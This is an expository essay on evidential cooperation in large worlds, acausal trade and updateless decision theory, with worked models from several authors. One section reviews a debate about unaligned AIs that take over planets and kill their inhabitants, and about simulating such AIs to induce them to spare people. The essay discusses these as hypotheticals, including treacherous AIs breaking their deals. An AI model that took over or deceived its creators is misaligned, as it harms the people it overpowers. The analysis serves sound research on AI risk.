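If A and B think alike, A doesn't need to predict B in detail. Oesterheld adapts a game of Hofstadter's with 20 participants who cannot communicate. Each can either add $2 to every other participant's payoff or add $5 to her own. They get $38 each if everyone cooperates by choosing the first option, but only $5 each if everyone chooses the second. The organiser tells them he chose them because they think in similar ways about strange problems like this one. A participant who decides to cooperate can then expect many of the others to do the same, without studying any of them individually.

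Oesterheld thinks this argument seldom matters on Earth, because people usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide. It matters more if the universe is large enough to contain vast numbers of agents whom we will never observe. Oesterheld called the resulting idea multiverse-wide superrationality, but it is now known as evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

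For example, suppose you care only about reducing suffering, and there is little of it left where you live. You can do something worth 1 by your own standards, or something worth 100 to distant agents who value art, science and happy lives. Somewhere else, an agent who cares mostly about art may live in a world with plenty of art and a lot of suffering that she could easily relieve. If you help the distant agents, that is evidence that agents who reason like you, including her, will do the same for your values.

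In Oesterheld's simplest model, *n* agents with unrelated goals all make the same choice. Each can produce a benefit *b* for her own goals, or a benefit *c* for the goals of each of *k* agents chosen at random. If they all help themselves, each of them gets *b*. If they all help others, each has a *k*/*n* chance of benefiting from any one agent's choice. There are *n* such choices, so she can expect

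*n* × (*k*/*n*) × *c* = *kc*.

Helping others is therefore better whenever *kc* is greater than *b*. If each agent can help only one other, she should do so if she can serve that agent's goals even slightly more efficiently than her own. The model assumes a perfect link, which real agents will not have.

Nobody in this model has to repay the person who helped her. You might help agents who can do nothing for you and be helped by others whom you could never help. This makes ECL more like a mutual insurance pot than an exchange between two people, and A would not have to identify the one branch in which B is rich. But the benefits arrive outside A's branch. If she cares only about her own holdings in her own branch, ECL gives her no more reason to share than the neighbours' payments gave the owner whose house was still standing.

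Learning what others will do can also remove a participant's reason to cooperate. In another version of the game, a postal worker with a nearly perfect record at forecasting replies tells each participant what the others will do. One participant learns that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Her own choice now gives her almost no evidence about theirs, so she defects, and most of the others do the same after hearing similar forecasts. This resembles the Hirshleifer effect, because information that each participant would want for herself leaves the group worse off. Oesterheld argues that participants could have avoided this problem by committing beforehand to cooperate whatever the forecast, and that updateless participants would cooperate without a specific commitment.

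### A shared utility function

The argument is harder to make when the agents face different choices. Oesterheld imagines three players who own different amounts of strawberry and vanilla cake and can send each other pieces but cannot communicate. One likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry, another likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla, and the third likes both equally. Many ways of redistributing the cake would leave them all better off. But a player who sends someone a piece of strawberry cake cannot tell whether to expect vanilla in return, or how much.

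Oesterheld's solution is for the players to share a standard for judging actions, even if the actions themselves differ. Each player adopts a compromise utility function, and her doing so is evidence that similar players adopt the same one. Oesterheld places one condition on this function. If every player likes one prospect at least as much as another, the compromise must rank it at least as high. A theorem of Harsanyi's then implies that, apart from a choice of scale, the compromise is a weighted sum of the players' own utility functions,

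*u*\* = λ₁*u*₁ + λ₂*u*₂ + … + λₙ*u*ₙ,

where none of the weights has to be negative. If each player's utility is also a simple total of what happens in separate parts of the universe, each can maximise *u*\* in her own part without knowing what the others are doing.

Oesterheld argues that players who give their own goals extra weight would waste some of the possible gains. Suppose two players in symmetrical positions sometimes have to choose between a gain of *x* for themselves and a gain of *x* + ε for the other. If both favour their own goals, they will both take *x* whenever ε is small enough, and miss the extra ε. Oesterheld is moderately confident that biased weights always leave everyone with less than they could have had, but has no formal proof.

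Equal weights are the natural choice for A and B because their situations mirror each other. The compromise is then √(100 − *t*) + √(25 + *t*), which is highest when *t* is 37.5. If A adopts it, she splits everything equally with B, as Harsanyi's chooser would have done behind the veil. This assumes that she keeps the weights she would have chosen before learning that she was rich.

### Generations that can never meet

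Later generations cannot repay earlier ones for their help. Oesterheld models this with a long line of people, each of whom can take $2 for herself or give $5 to the next person. Suppose they think alike and do not know their places in the line. Each probably has someone before her who will make the same choice. She can therefore expect $5 if she gives and $2 if she doesn't, so she gives.

If they know their places, the first person takes the $2 because nobody comes before her. The second can work this out, so she expects nothing from the first and takes the $2 too, and the same reasoning applies to everyone after her. Updateless people would still give, because giving was the best policy before they learned their places.

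Rawls met a similar difficulty when he asked how much each generation should save for the next. The parties behind his veil know that they all belong to one generation, but not which one. They cannot change whether earlier generations saved, so if they care only about their own standard of living, they will choose to save nothing. Rawls and the philosopher Jane English responded by requiring the parties to choose the principle they would want earlier generations to have followed.

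Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025), in *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance*, find this requirement somewhat ad hoc and argue that it leaves a more serious problem unsolved. In their example, a first generation can either save and create a second generation with a much higher standard of living, or save nothing and leave no descendants. If its members choose a principle behind the veil, they can reason that the second generation's existence depends on their choice while their own does not, so they must be the first generation. They then choose to save nothing.

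Gustafsson and Mogensen reject the assumption that the parties see themselves as causing society to have the principles they choose. On their *Evidential View*, the parties treat their agreement only as evidence about which principles society has, and they choose the agreement that would be the best news for them. Agreeing to save is evidence that the second generation exists, and the parties might belong to it. They can no longer deduce that they are the first generation, because they don't think anyone's existence depends causally on their choice.

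The same change solves Rawls's original difficulty. The parties assume that every generation complies with the principles they choose, so agreeing to save is evidence that earlier generations saved for them. Purely self-interested parties then have a reason to save for people who can never repay them.

How much they would agree to save depends on how they judge their chances of belonging to a generation that might never exist. Suppose the first generation can have a wellbeing of 5 and no descendants. If it saves, its own wellbeing is 1, and there is an even chance that a second generation of the same size will exist with a wellbeing of 13. Gustafsson and Mogensen compare three ways for the parties to value saving:

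| How the parties judge their chances | Value of saving | Value of not saving |
|---|---|---|
| They are equally likely to be in either generation | (1 + 13)/2 = 7 | 5 |
| They are equally likely to be in any possible position | (1 + 13 + 1)/3 = 5 | 5 |
| They use the real odds of each outcome, and are equally likely to be anyone who exists in it | ½ × (1 + 13)/2 + ½ × 1 = 4 | 5 |

Gustafsson and Mogensen favour the calculation that gives 4. It leads to *ex post average utilitarianism*, the principle of maximising the expected average wellbeing of the people who exist. The other two calculations can lead the parties, over a series of choices, to a plan that is certain to be worse for everyone than another available plan. In one example, parties who treat the generations as equally likely end up with a wellbeing of 2 or 10, depending on chance, when another plan would have given them 3 or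 11. No second generation exists under either plan. The parties reject the better plan because they foresee that they would abandon it halfway through.

This shows how people who can never bargain with one another could still have terms that each of them would accept out of self-interest. But it depends largely on the parties assuming that every generation complies, which links the generations' choices perfectly, and on their not knowing which generation they belong to. A real first generation that knew it was first would be like the first person in Oesterheld's line, since its saving would be no evidence that anybody had saved for it. If it cared only about its own standard of living, it would save only if it were updateless. Gustafsson and Mogensen don't need to supply a motive for saving, because they are asking what justice requires, but an insurance scheme that pays out afterwards does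 need to give people a motive to pay.

Their contract also covers only people who exist at some time, past, present or future. They are reluctant to include merely possible people, who would help to choose principles they would never live under. Such people would also have to compare existing with never existing, and Gustafsson and Mogensen doubt that this comparison makes sense.

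## The view that some insurance always comes too late

Gustafsson and Mogensen excluded merely possible people from their contract because such people would never live under its principles. Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, reaches a similar limit by asking who would benefit. He considers the pre-existence deal, an imagined agreement among all possible agents, made before any of them exists. An agent that honoured it would give some weight to every set of values it might have had, and would ignore the fact that it exists and the others do not.

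The arguments for honouring such a deal closely resemble those for taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Armstrong thinks the similarity is superficial, because an agent that already exists gains nothing, by its own standards, from a deal with agents that don't exist.

### When changing how you decide is profitable

Even a causal decision theorist gains by resolving to take only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, if the predictor examines her after she resolves. Armstrong counts this heavily against causal decision theory, because its followers would abandon it if they could. But they would still take both boxes if the predictor had examined them before they resolved, because they don't believe that anything they do now could be connected with a prediction already made.

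*Functional decision theory* removes this restriction. Its followers treat a choice as the output of a procedure and consider everything that depends on that output, including past predictions of it. Armstrong imagines a hybrid agent that understands these connections but still chooses as a causal decision theorist would. The hybrid would immediately convert itself fully to functional decision theory and take one box in every version of the problem, even if the predictor had filled or emptied the box long ago, because agents that take one box get the million.

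Suppose the hybrid first hears of the counterfactual mugging when Omega tells it that it has lost the toss. If it had thought about such offers earlier, it would have converted itself and would now pay. Armstrong thinks any reasonable agent will convert early, but this one hasn't, and the chance of a reward has already gone. He grants that there may be arguments for paying from symmetry or from some ideal of rationality, but he sees no argument from profit. Paying after losing the toss leaves an agent poorer than refusing would, whereas people who take one box in Newcomb's problem leave richer than those who take both.

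Armstrong then replaces the coin with a multiplication. Omega asks for the money because 17 × 19 = 323, and would have paid out if the product had been something else. Most people need a moment to work this out, and are uncertain until they do. Armstrong thinks they should clearly do the multiplication rather than use that moment to commit themselves to paying. He would say the same about a question on your favourite books that you could answer after a little thought. An agent that first thinks about the mugging when it hears that the coin landed tails is in the same position. It learned the result before it had committed itself to paying, which Armstrong regards as good luck that it has no reason to undo.

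An updateless agent has a reply to the arithmetic example. If both answers seem equally likely during the moment of doubt, a commitment to pay is worth $4,950, as it was before the toss. Doing the sum first and then refusing is worth nothing, because Omega would have foreseen the refusal. The example therefore doesn't refute the updateless calculation, but it does make it less appealing, because the ignorance that is supposed to govern the decision lasts about a second and anyone can end it by doing the sum.

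### Insurance against never existing

Most agents can avoid being surprised in this way by thinking ahead, but an agent that does not exist yet cannot. In Armstrong's example, Omega tells you there was an even chance that you would have come into existence with radically different values, which you now find stupid. Do you have any reason to serve those values?

Suppose you have 100 units to spend on restoring old buildings, and the person who might have existed in your place would have spent them on ornamental hedges. Each of you has a utility equal to the square root of the units that go to your own cause. If you were equally likely to exist, your expected utility without a deal was 5, because your cause would get either 100 units or none. Agreeing to split the units evenly, whichever of you came to exist, would have guaranteed each of you a utility of 7.07, so you would both have agreed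 before knowing who would exist. But you do exist, and keeping the deal would lower your utility from 10 to 7.07.

A was in a similar position once she had her 100 units, except that she had earlier been uncertain and could have signed a contract with B or made herself updateless. You never had that chance, because you already had your values when you were first able to act. This is why Armstrong says that insurance against never existing always comes too late.

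Armstrong makes an exception for simulation. If someone had simulated both of you beforehand and let the simulations negotiate, they could have reached a deal that benefited them but still not you. But if you could not tell whether you were the simulation, agreeing might benefit you. Armstrong had previously argued that it should make no difference whether a predictor simulates an agent or predicts it in some other way, and he now thinks that argument was wrong.

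Armstrong also considers the claim that an ideal functional decision theorist ought to honour the deal for some abstract reason. A functional decision theorist who did not honour it would never want to change, because changing would bring no profit. Causal decision theorists, by contrast, would rewrite themselves at the first opportunity. He adds that humans are not ideal functional decision theorists, so neither they nor the agents they create need to honour the deal.

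There are two exceptions. First, a large network of agents might commit itself to the pre-existence deal and enforce it on everybody else. Others would then benefit from complying, but only because of the enforcement. The second exception arises if *modal realism*, the view that every possible world exists, is true. In that case, if you care about what happens to old buildings in the world where the hedge-lover was born, you have something to gain from a deal with her. Armstrong regards this as ordinary acausal trade, since he sees no philosophical distinction between another world and a part of this one that is too far away to affect.

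### The updateless reply

An updateless agent would say that Armstrong asks about profit at the wrong point, and that the right policy is the one that does best across all the ways you might have turned out. By that standard, splitting the units beats keeping them by 7.07 to 5. On this view, it doesn't matter that you learned your values before you could think about policies, just as it doesn't matter that you learned the result of the toss before you heard of Omega.

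This assumes that the right policy is the one that looks best from a certain state of knowledge, even if the agent was never in that state. The usual arguments for being updateless do not establish this, because they begin with an earlier self who would have wanted to bind a later one. Wei Dai and Anthony DiGiovanni argued over a standard case of this kind in the comments on David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). A driver finds you dying in the desert and will take you to town only if he predicts that you will pay him from a cash machine there. Once you are at the machine, you would be better off keeping your money.

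DiGiovanni cares only about the real world. He thinks that people who act as if they cared about unreal ones are relying on a norm of consistency over time, and he sees no independent reason to accept that norm. Dai found this puzzling. The later self knows strictly more than the earlier one, so why would someone who cares only about the real world ever want to overrule her later self? DiGiovanni answered that the later self has different incentives because of what she knows. (Dai himself no longer fully endorses updateless decision theory, though he knows of no specific theory that he thinks is better.)

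Both of them could appeal to a traveller who was actually in the desert and wanted to be someone who pays. The person with the old buildings has no earlier self who wanted to pay, so a demand for consistency with her earlier self gives her no reason to do so. If she honours the deal, it must be because she cares about what would have happened in a world that may not exist, or because she thinks rationality requires her to act as though she cared. Armstrong's argument is strong against anyone who wants a selfish reason to pay, but has little force against someone who already accepts either of these other reasons.

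### A bargain between civilisations

The most detailed dispute over a concrete deal of this kind concerns civilisations that build powerful AI. Some may keep control of it, while others may lose control to an AI that doesn't care about them and may kill them. Matolcsi proposes that civilisations that keep control should compensate AIs elsewhere for sparing the civilisations that lost control.

In his version, a successful civilisation runs many simulations of societies that are about to build such an AI. When an AI takes over one of these societies, the simulators watch what it does. They want it to leave the inhabitants alive and free, and to modify itself so that it will protect them for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes intelligent enough to work out whether it is in a simulation. If it complies, the simulators give it 10 real planets; otherwise it can expect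 at most a server to run on.

An AI that takes over a real planet cannot tell that the planet is real. Suppose it wants as many planets as possible and sparing the inhabitants means giving up one. Sparing them is then the better choice whenever it thinks the chance that it is in such a simulation is above one in eleven. This does not involve tricking the AI, despite the title of the post, *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. A footnote to the post describes the scheme as people in more successful worlds using their resources to rescue themselves in unluckier ones.

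Matolcsi was replying to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares had argued in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* that an AI that wants paperclips will cooperate only if cooperating gets it more paperclips. People who release such an AI in return for half the universe must be able to tell whether it will keep its word. If they release it on a hunch, a treacherous AI gets out just as easily as an honest one and ends up with twice as many paperclips. Matolcsi's scheme avoids this problem because the civilisations that reward the AI have already succeeded and see how it behaves before they reward it.

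An AI may give up little by sparing a planet's inhabitants. Doing so might delay its expansion into space, and every year of delay puts some galaxies permanently out of reach. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would make the AI lose at most one part in 100 million of the resources it could otherwise obtain. He thinks enough people want to protect their friends and families that they could easily set aside one part in ten million.

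Several commenters doubted that the simulations contributed anything. Soares argued that an AI that cares about the wider universe will consider how much it stands to receive, and that the number of simulated copies is irrelevant. Matolcsi largely agreed about AIs of that kind, but thought that the first AI to take over might reason more simply. Armstrong's allowance would apply to such an AI, since it could not tell whether it was simulated. That uncertainty gives the AI a reason to accept the deal, but doesn't give the successful civilisation a reason to offer it, because that civilisation knows it has won.

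Matolcsi wanted to commit himself now, while he was frightened, because he expected that a later self who had been safe for a million years would find the payment a waste of good planets. Dai replied that this was one agent yelling at another, like a child promising to spend all his future money on comic books and action figures, which the adult would simply ignore. Matolcsi thought that a rich adult usually would honour such a promise if it cost him only one part in 100 million of his fortune. Dai was unconvinced, because extra money matters less to an adult the more he has, whereas people who wanted to fill the universe with good lives would value the last planet as much as the first. Matolcsi later agreed that nobody should make a very direct commitment yet, partly because agents who trade acausally may be open to blackmail.

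### How many winners there are

Soares had a separate worry about who would have the resources to offer in a trade. Matolcsi was relying on *Everett branches*, the many versions of history that all exist according to one interpretation of quantum mechanics. If humanity loses control of its AI here, perhaps it keeps control in other branches, and the people there can provide them.

Soares argues that even if you give humanity a 50% chance of success, you shouldn't conclude that it succeeds in half of the branches. You may be uncertain about facts that are the same in every branch, such as how hard it is to make an AI share human values. If the problem is too hard for people like us, nearly every branch fails. Soares thought that success might then require something like 75 separate quantum coin flips to land the right way, which would leave survivors in only 2^−75 of the branches, or about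 one in 4 × 10^22. At that ratio, the survivors could give away everything and still not buy back a single star for the losers.

An earlier starting point in history gives more survivors, because small accidents have had longer to add up. But those survivors have less in common with the people they would be saving, and they have many more doomed populations to choose from. Soares thought moving the starting point only replaced one problem with the other.

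Matolcsi replied that quantum accidents settle which child a couple conceives, so if 50 years of such accidents could change humanity's prospects by no more than 2^−75, nobody's life's work could change them by more than that either. Soares would then do more good by buying bed nets against malaria than through his career. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, argued that if Soares's existence lowers the chance of disaster by even one in ten billion, then a small amount of quantum luck some 35 years ago was enough to make that difference. Greenblatt admitted that one surviving branch in ten billion would still be a poor basis for trade.

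Soares accepted that 75 flips would very likely be enough if they began 50 years ago. His best guess was that more than 75 would be needed if they began now, but he said he had not thought about it in detail. He had also argued that distant rescuers would not know which civilisations had really lost control, so they would waste resources on AIs that had never existed. After a private discussion with Matolcsi, he agreed that rescuers could instead look for real alien societies in their own part of space that were about to lose control, and make offers to them.

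### The smoker and the planets

Greenblatt suggested a larger pool, which was not in Matolcsi's original post. Before people had heard of the risk from AI, they did not know how competent their civilisation would be at handling it. Many alien civilisations must have been similarly ignorant. All of these civilisations would have liked an agreement under which each one that succeeds spends at least a thousandth of its resources on saving those that fail, provided that the failures would have done the same if they had succeeded.

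Whether this is enough depends on how many members succeed. Suppose that each member would control the same amount if it succeeded, that each one that succeeds gives a thousandth of that, and that an AI wants at least one part in 100 million for sparing its planet.

| Share of members that succeed | Offer to the AI in each failed civilisation | Offer compared with the AI's price |
|---|---|---|
| One half | One part in 1,000 | 100,000 times as much |
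| One in 1,000 | About one part in a million | About 100 times as much |
| One in ten billion | One part in ten trillion | One 100,000th as much |
| 2^−75 | About one part in 4 × 10^25 | Practically nothing |

Greenblatt thought that even if the problem proved very hard, more than one in 1,000 of the civilisations that look about as competent as ours would succeed. Soares feared that their failures would be much more closely correlated than this estimate implies, like claims on an insurer whose customers all live on one flood plain. The last two rows show what happens if the payers are as rare as in the argument about humanity's own branches. The whole scheme depends on which of these guesses is right, and nobody has a good way to decide between them.

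Soares's main objection would apply even if the pool were rich enough. A competent civilisation could discover that it was competent by thinking a little harder, and would then have no reason to join. Similarly, people do not share a cancer insurance pool with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour in his throat. He could plead that they would have wanted to join before they checked who had tumours. In Soares's view, they could correctly answer that they don't smoke, though they might still help him out of charity.

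Greenblatt replied that this was the counterfactual mugging again. Omega could base its offer on whether the twentieth digit of pi is odd, and you could look up the digit before deciding. He asked Soares to imagine planets that each put their chance of losing control at 50 percent. With more thought, each could find out whether its real chance was 99.99999 percent or 0.0000001 percent. Before finding out, every planet would rather make the deal than learn its chance first and then decide whether to join. Likewise, the smoker could have joined the pool at age ten.

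Armstrong's example is the same, except that it uses 17 × 19 instead of a digit of pi. Armstrong thinks the agent should calculate the product and act on the answer, while Greenblatt thinks it should act as it would have wanted to act before it knew the answer.

### Which knowledge to set aside

Soares agrees with Armstrong only partly. He expects that competent civilisations will look for points at which their own history could have gone wrong, and will spend resources to save the branches where it did. They will do this because they give no special status to the branch they happen to be in when they compare a universe in which they help with one in which they don't, not because of an earlier promise. He explains paying the driver in the same way. When he stands at the cash machine and imagines refusing to pay, he imagines dying in the desert.

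Soares and Greenblatt both set aside the knowledge of which branch they occupy, but they disagree about whether a civilisation should also set aside the knowledge that it is competent. Greenblatt judges the deal from a state in which the civilisations cannot yet tell themselves apart. Matolcsi likewise described the hope that civilisations in some sense enter the contract "while they are still behind the veil of ignorance". Soares judges the deal from the state a competent civilisation is in once it has thought about the offer at all.

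He had two reasons for refusing to go back further. One is that a competent civilisation has better ways to use the resources it sets aside for insurance. For example, if it might contain a small group of rogues who could launch a dangerous AI before it is ready, it could work out fairly precisely what that AI would want and make the AI an offer directly. That protects the civilisation far more reliably than helping strangers who cannot see it and cannot make their behaviour depend on what it does.

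The other is that ignoring information has a downside, which the deal ought to make up for. The downside is tiny for a late digit of pi, but ignoring your own competence may mean reasoning badly on purpose. Soares compared the pool to a contract that becomes void if you read the fine print, and thought that sensible civilisations would suspect the other members of trying to cheat them.

This is a good objection to a pool whose members must set aside what they know about how well they think. It is weaker against another version of Greenblatt's argument, in which nobody has to set aside anything they know. Someone who now believes that humanity has an 80 or 90 percent chance of losing control, and who badly wants people to survive, is already uncertain about the outcome and would benefit from the insurance today. Her premium would be higher than a more promising civilisation's.

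But she cannot make the payment. James Faville pointed out in the same discussion that present-day humans can neither rescue aliens nor make their own decisions depend on what aliens decide. The payer would be humanity's successor, probably an AI that a successful humanity had built. Faville did not see why that AI's reasoning should be linked to the competence of the people who made it. The AI could consider the physical facts about their history while setting aside the logical facts that determined whether such people would succeed, much as it might set aside the value of a digit of pi.

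Armstrong's problem applies here too, because that AI was never uncertain about whether humanity would fail. If humanity had failed, the AI would never have existed. The deal would therefore insure it against never existing. By Armstrong's test, it has nothing to gain by taking part unless the failed branches are real and it cares about the people in them. Matolcsi assumes that the branches are real. Greenblatt thinks the deal would work even if they were not, as long as the AI is updateless and starts from reasonable odds.

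Greenblatt agreed with Soares that kindness was more likely than insurance to save a failed civilisation. He guessed that, if kindness did not already provide most of what was needed, insurance had perhaps a 35 percent chance of mattering on his own view of the risks, and 20 percent on Soares's.

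## How strongly the parties must be linked

When A decided whether to share her 100 units with B, she assumed that B would give in B's branch exactly when she gave in her own. Few real counterparts would match her choice so reliably. A may doubt that B thinks as she does, that B can predict her, or that B exists at all, and each doubt lowers the return she can expect from giving.

*Link strength*, written *d*, is the probability that B gives if A gives, minus the probability that B gives if A does not. If B has a 90 percent chance of giving when A gives and a 10 percent chance when A keeps everything, *d* is 0.8. If B is an exact copy of A in the same position, *d* is 1. If B is a stranger whose choice has nothing to do with A's, *d* is 0, even if B is very generous, because A would receive the same gift whatever she did.

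### A weaker link between A and B

The figures here extend the pooling example as an illustration and are not a published result. As before, A either cares about her poor counterpart in B's branch as much as about herself, or is updateless and started with even odds. If she gives *t* units, her utility in her own branch falls from 10 to √(100 − *t*). A gift of the same size in B's branch would raise utility there from 5 to √(25 + *t*), but A can credit her own giving with only a fraction *d* of that rise. By her own estimate, then, giving is worth

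√(100 − *t*) − 10 + *d*(√(25 + *t*) − 5).

She should keep giving until the last unit costs her as much as she expects it to bring. The last unit costs 1/(2√(100 − *t*)) and brings *d*/(2√(25 + *t*)). These are equal when

√(25 + *t*) = *d*√(100 − *t*).

Squaring both sides and solving for *t* gives

*t* = (100*d*² − 25)/(1 + *d*²).

This is the same formula as for an A who gives her counterpart's utility a weight *w*, with *d* in place of *w*. If both her concern and her link are partial, *w* and *d* are multiplied. An A with a weight of 0.8 and a link of 0.8 acts as if she had a single discount of 0.64, and gives about 11 units.

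Putting the best *t* into the first expression gives A an estimated gain of √(125(1 + *d*²)) − 10 − 5*d*, which is about 0.81 when the link is perfect.

| Link strength | Units A gives | Share of the full gain, by A's own estimate | Share of the full gain if both do give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 30.9 | 67% | 97% |
| 0.8 | 23.8 | 39% | 88% |
| 0.7 | 16.1 | 18% | 70% |
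| 0.6 | 8.1 | 5% | 42% |
| 0.5 or less | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The last column is much higher than the one before it because the first few units given do the most good. If A and B each give 23.8 units when rich, they get 88 percent of what a contract would have given them, even though neither could count on it. A weak link mostly reduces the motive to give. At a strength of 0.6, A's estimated gain is worth less than one of her 100 units, so the effort of working this out could easily outweigh it.

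The cut-off is at one half because giving up her first unit lowers A's utility by 0.05 and would raise the utility of someone with 25 units by 0.1. The cut-off is lower if the parties are more unequal. If the poor party had 1 unit instead of 25, A would give at any link above 0.1. The cut-off also depends on how fast utility flattens out. With logarithmic utility, the best transfer becomes (100*d* − 25)/(1 + *d*), and A starts giving at a link of 0.25.

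In Moorhouse's race between the US and China, the winner holds 10,000 units, the loser holds 1, and both have logarithmic utility. The link, *d*, only has to exceed one in 10,000 for the winner to share. If *d* were 0.1, a winner who gave the other branch full weight would hand over about 908 units. The famous thought experiments also need only a weak link. Taking only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem is worthwhile if *d* is above 0.001, and an updateless agent should pay Omega if *d* is above 0.01. People who get their intuitions from these cases may underestimate how strong a link two moderately unequal parties need.

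### Fewer partners, each giving less

Armstrong imagines agents in separate rooms who never meet. Each acts only in its own room, where it can give up some utility to raise another agent's, and none knows for certain who is in the other rooms.

Suppose two agents in separate rooms can help each other, but helping gets harder the more they do it. Once an agent has raised the other's utility by *x*, raising it further costs *x* per unit. If both are sure that the other exists, each raises the other's utility by 1 at a total cost of ½, and comes out ½ ahead. If each instead thinks the other exists with probability *q*, each stops helping when the cost of a further unit reaches *q*. This help costs each agent *q*²/2, and each expects to receive *q* × *q*, for an expected gain of *q*²/2. If *q* falls from 1 to ½, the expected gain falls to a quarter of its original size.

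Armstrong calls this the *double decrease*. The partner is less likely to exist, and a partner that does exist gives less because it has the same doubts about you. Similarly, a weaker link between A and B lowers both the value A puts on each unit B might give and the number of units either of them would offer.

Having fewer partners reduces the gains less than having weaker belief in each of them. If helping one partner makes it neither easier nor harder to help another, *n* possible partners who each exist with probability *q* are worth *nq*²/2, so a hundred partners who each have a one-in-ten chance of existing are worth as much as one who certainly exists. Losing partners reduces the gains more if a single action can help several at once, because each loss makes that action less worthwhile for those who remain.

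Agents with no causal contact must rely on general knowledge of what kinds of agent the universe is likely to contain to judge whether a trading partner exists. This puts rare kinds of agent at a disadvantage because, as Armstrong points out, they cannot announce themselves to such partners. A rare agent's own existence is some evidence that its kind is more common than it seemed, but only agents of that kind have this evidence, so they will mostly trade with one another.

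Unusual agents also have less reason to take part. In Armstrong's example, many people share the same goals and are going to put one of them in charge of everything. By coincidence they choose you, and your way of making decisions has no connection with anyone else's. Distant agents cannot know this, and your decision makes no difference to how they treat humanity, so you may as well keep everything. The community cannot exploit this loophole by planning to choose you, because the choice would then no longer be unlikely. Armstrong adds that if every agent is unusual enough, and their goals differ enough, there may be no acausal trade at all.

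An insurance pool has the same problem if each member's circumstances are unique. Strangers can easily imagine a house fire, but a civilisation that failed in some strange way may get no help because no successful civilisation imagined that kind of failure.

### A bargain with uncertain partners

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, puts these doubts into a general model of ECL, in which agents cooperate because their choices are evidence about the choices of similar agents elsewhere. Each of *n* players lives in a separate part of the universe and has a *type*, which covers both its values and its circumstances. A player knows its own type and has beliefs about everyone else's. Treutlein assumes that a player's utility is a simple total of what each player does for it. A player can then expect

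(what it does for itself) + (*n* − 1) × Σ (chance that another player has a given type) × (what a player of that type does for it).

If there are very many players, the first term hardly matters. Suppose you care about art and decide to spend half your effort on other people's causes. The effort you withdraw from art is negligible on the scale of the universe, but your decision is also evidence that the other art-lovers are withdrawing theirs. Compromise is therefore worthwhile only if you gain more from the other types than you lose through your own, with each type weighted by how common you believe it to be.

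Treutlein illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma that has two types of player. A player who cooperates produces 2 units of utility for players of each type, while one who acts selfishly produces 3 for its own type and nothing for the other. Any other player is equally likely to be of either type, and players of the same type always act alike. With one other player, even a perfect link between the types is not enough to favor cooperation. Cooperating brings 4 units, 2 from each player, while acting selfishly brings 3 plus an even chance of another 3, or 4.5 on average. With ten others, a perfect link is enough, because cooperating brings 22 units and acting selfishly brings 18 on average.

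Under these payoffs, the link between the two types must be at least 0.6 when there are ten other players. Adding players lowers this requirement only slightly, and never below 0.5, because it adds as many players with your own values as with the other type's.

Treutlein models this reasoning with *dependency equilibria*, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. An ordinary Nash equilibrium cannot represent it, because each player treats the others' actions as independent of its own, so every player in Treutlein's model would pursue only its own goals. A dependency equilibrium is a shared belief about what everyone will do, in which one player's action can be evidence about another's. Every action that is possible for a player under this belief must be at least as good for that player as any alternative, given what each action would indicate about the others. For two copies in a prisoner's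 dilemma, a belief that they will either both cooperate or both defect can support cooperation.

Treutlein proves that if every player would do at least as well under some set of actions as in a Nash equilibrium, those actions form a dependency equilibrium. The proof constructs a belief that if any player departed from those actions, the rest would go back to acting selfishly. This belief makes cooperating worthwhile for everybody, but the theorem gives no reason to think it is correct. Treutlein also proves that if the players' actions are independent, the only dependency equilibria are Nash equilibria. A can therefore use the concept to work out which beliefs about B would justify giving, but she still has to find out whether any of them is true.

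### How fast the gains fall

Treutlein then works out some toy examples. There are two types with equal resources, and spending on either type's goals has diminishing returns, so both do better by spreading their spending. They settle on the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of their gains, which here treats them alike. Let *q* be the chance, in a player's view, that any other player has the other type. The largest value he considers is one half. If returns follow a square root, trading raises a player's expected utility by a proportion of

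√(1 − 2*q*(1 − *q*))/(1 − *q*) − 1.

The table gives the results of this formula and of his corresponding one for logarithmic returns, where the amount of resources also matters.

| Chance that another player has the other type | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns, 100 units | Logarithmic returns, a billion units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 1 in 4 | 5% | 17% | 30% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.6% | 3% | 9% |

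In the square-root column, lowering the belief from one half to one quarter removes nearly seven eighths of the gain, which Treutlein takes to confirm the double decrease. With logarithmic returns and vast resources, the same change leaves about a third of the gain. He connects this result to Eric Drexler's idea of a "Paretotopia", a world so rich that getting any deal matters much more to everyone than getting a bigger share of it. The case for paying out afterwards is therefore strongest where the prizes are enormous and the parties care mainly about not ending up with nothing.

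A player may also suspect that some of the others do not reason in a linked way. Treutlein models this by splitting each type into cooperators, who use an equivalent way of deciding, and everyone else, whose actions are independent of the cooperators' actions. He finds that doubting whether a type is linked to you has the same effect as believing that the type is rarer. If there are enough players, it doesn't matter that most are unlinked as long as the unlinked ones are spread evenly across the types, but it matters a great deal if they are concentrated among types whose values differ from yours.

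### Links that follow values

In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) sketches a model of decision-making to argue that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. He thinks this is a reason to doubt that ECL should guide humans and early AI systems, and probably advanced superintelligences too.

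In Treutlein's model, this would greatly reduce the gains from cooperation. Suppose half of all distant agents share your values, and you are linked to all of them but to only a third of the rest. Three quarters of the agents linked to you then share your values. In the square-root case, your gain from cooperating drops from 41 percent to 5 percent, even though the number of agents with other values hasn't changed. If you are linked to only one in nine of the agents with other values, it drops to 0.6 percent.

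It is easy to see how a link might follow values. Someone deciding whether to compromise asks, among other things, what the compromise would do for the things she cares about. An agent with the same values puts the same facts into that calculation and is likely to get the same answer. An agent with other values may reason just as carefully and in the same style, yet find that the deal looks worse from where it stands. Such differences would weaken exactly the links that insurance needs, because agents who agree about everything have nothing to trade. (A and B are better placed than most. Each wants more units for herself, and swapping their names turns one's problem into the other's.)

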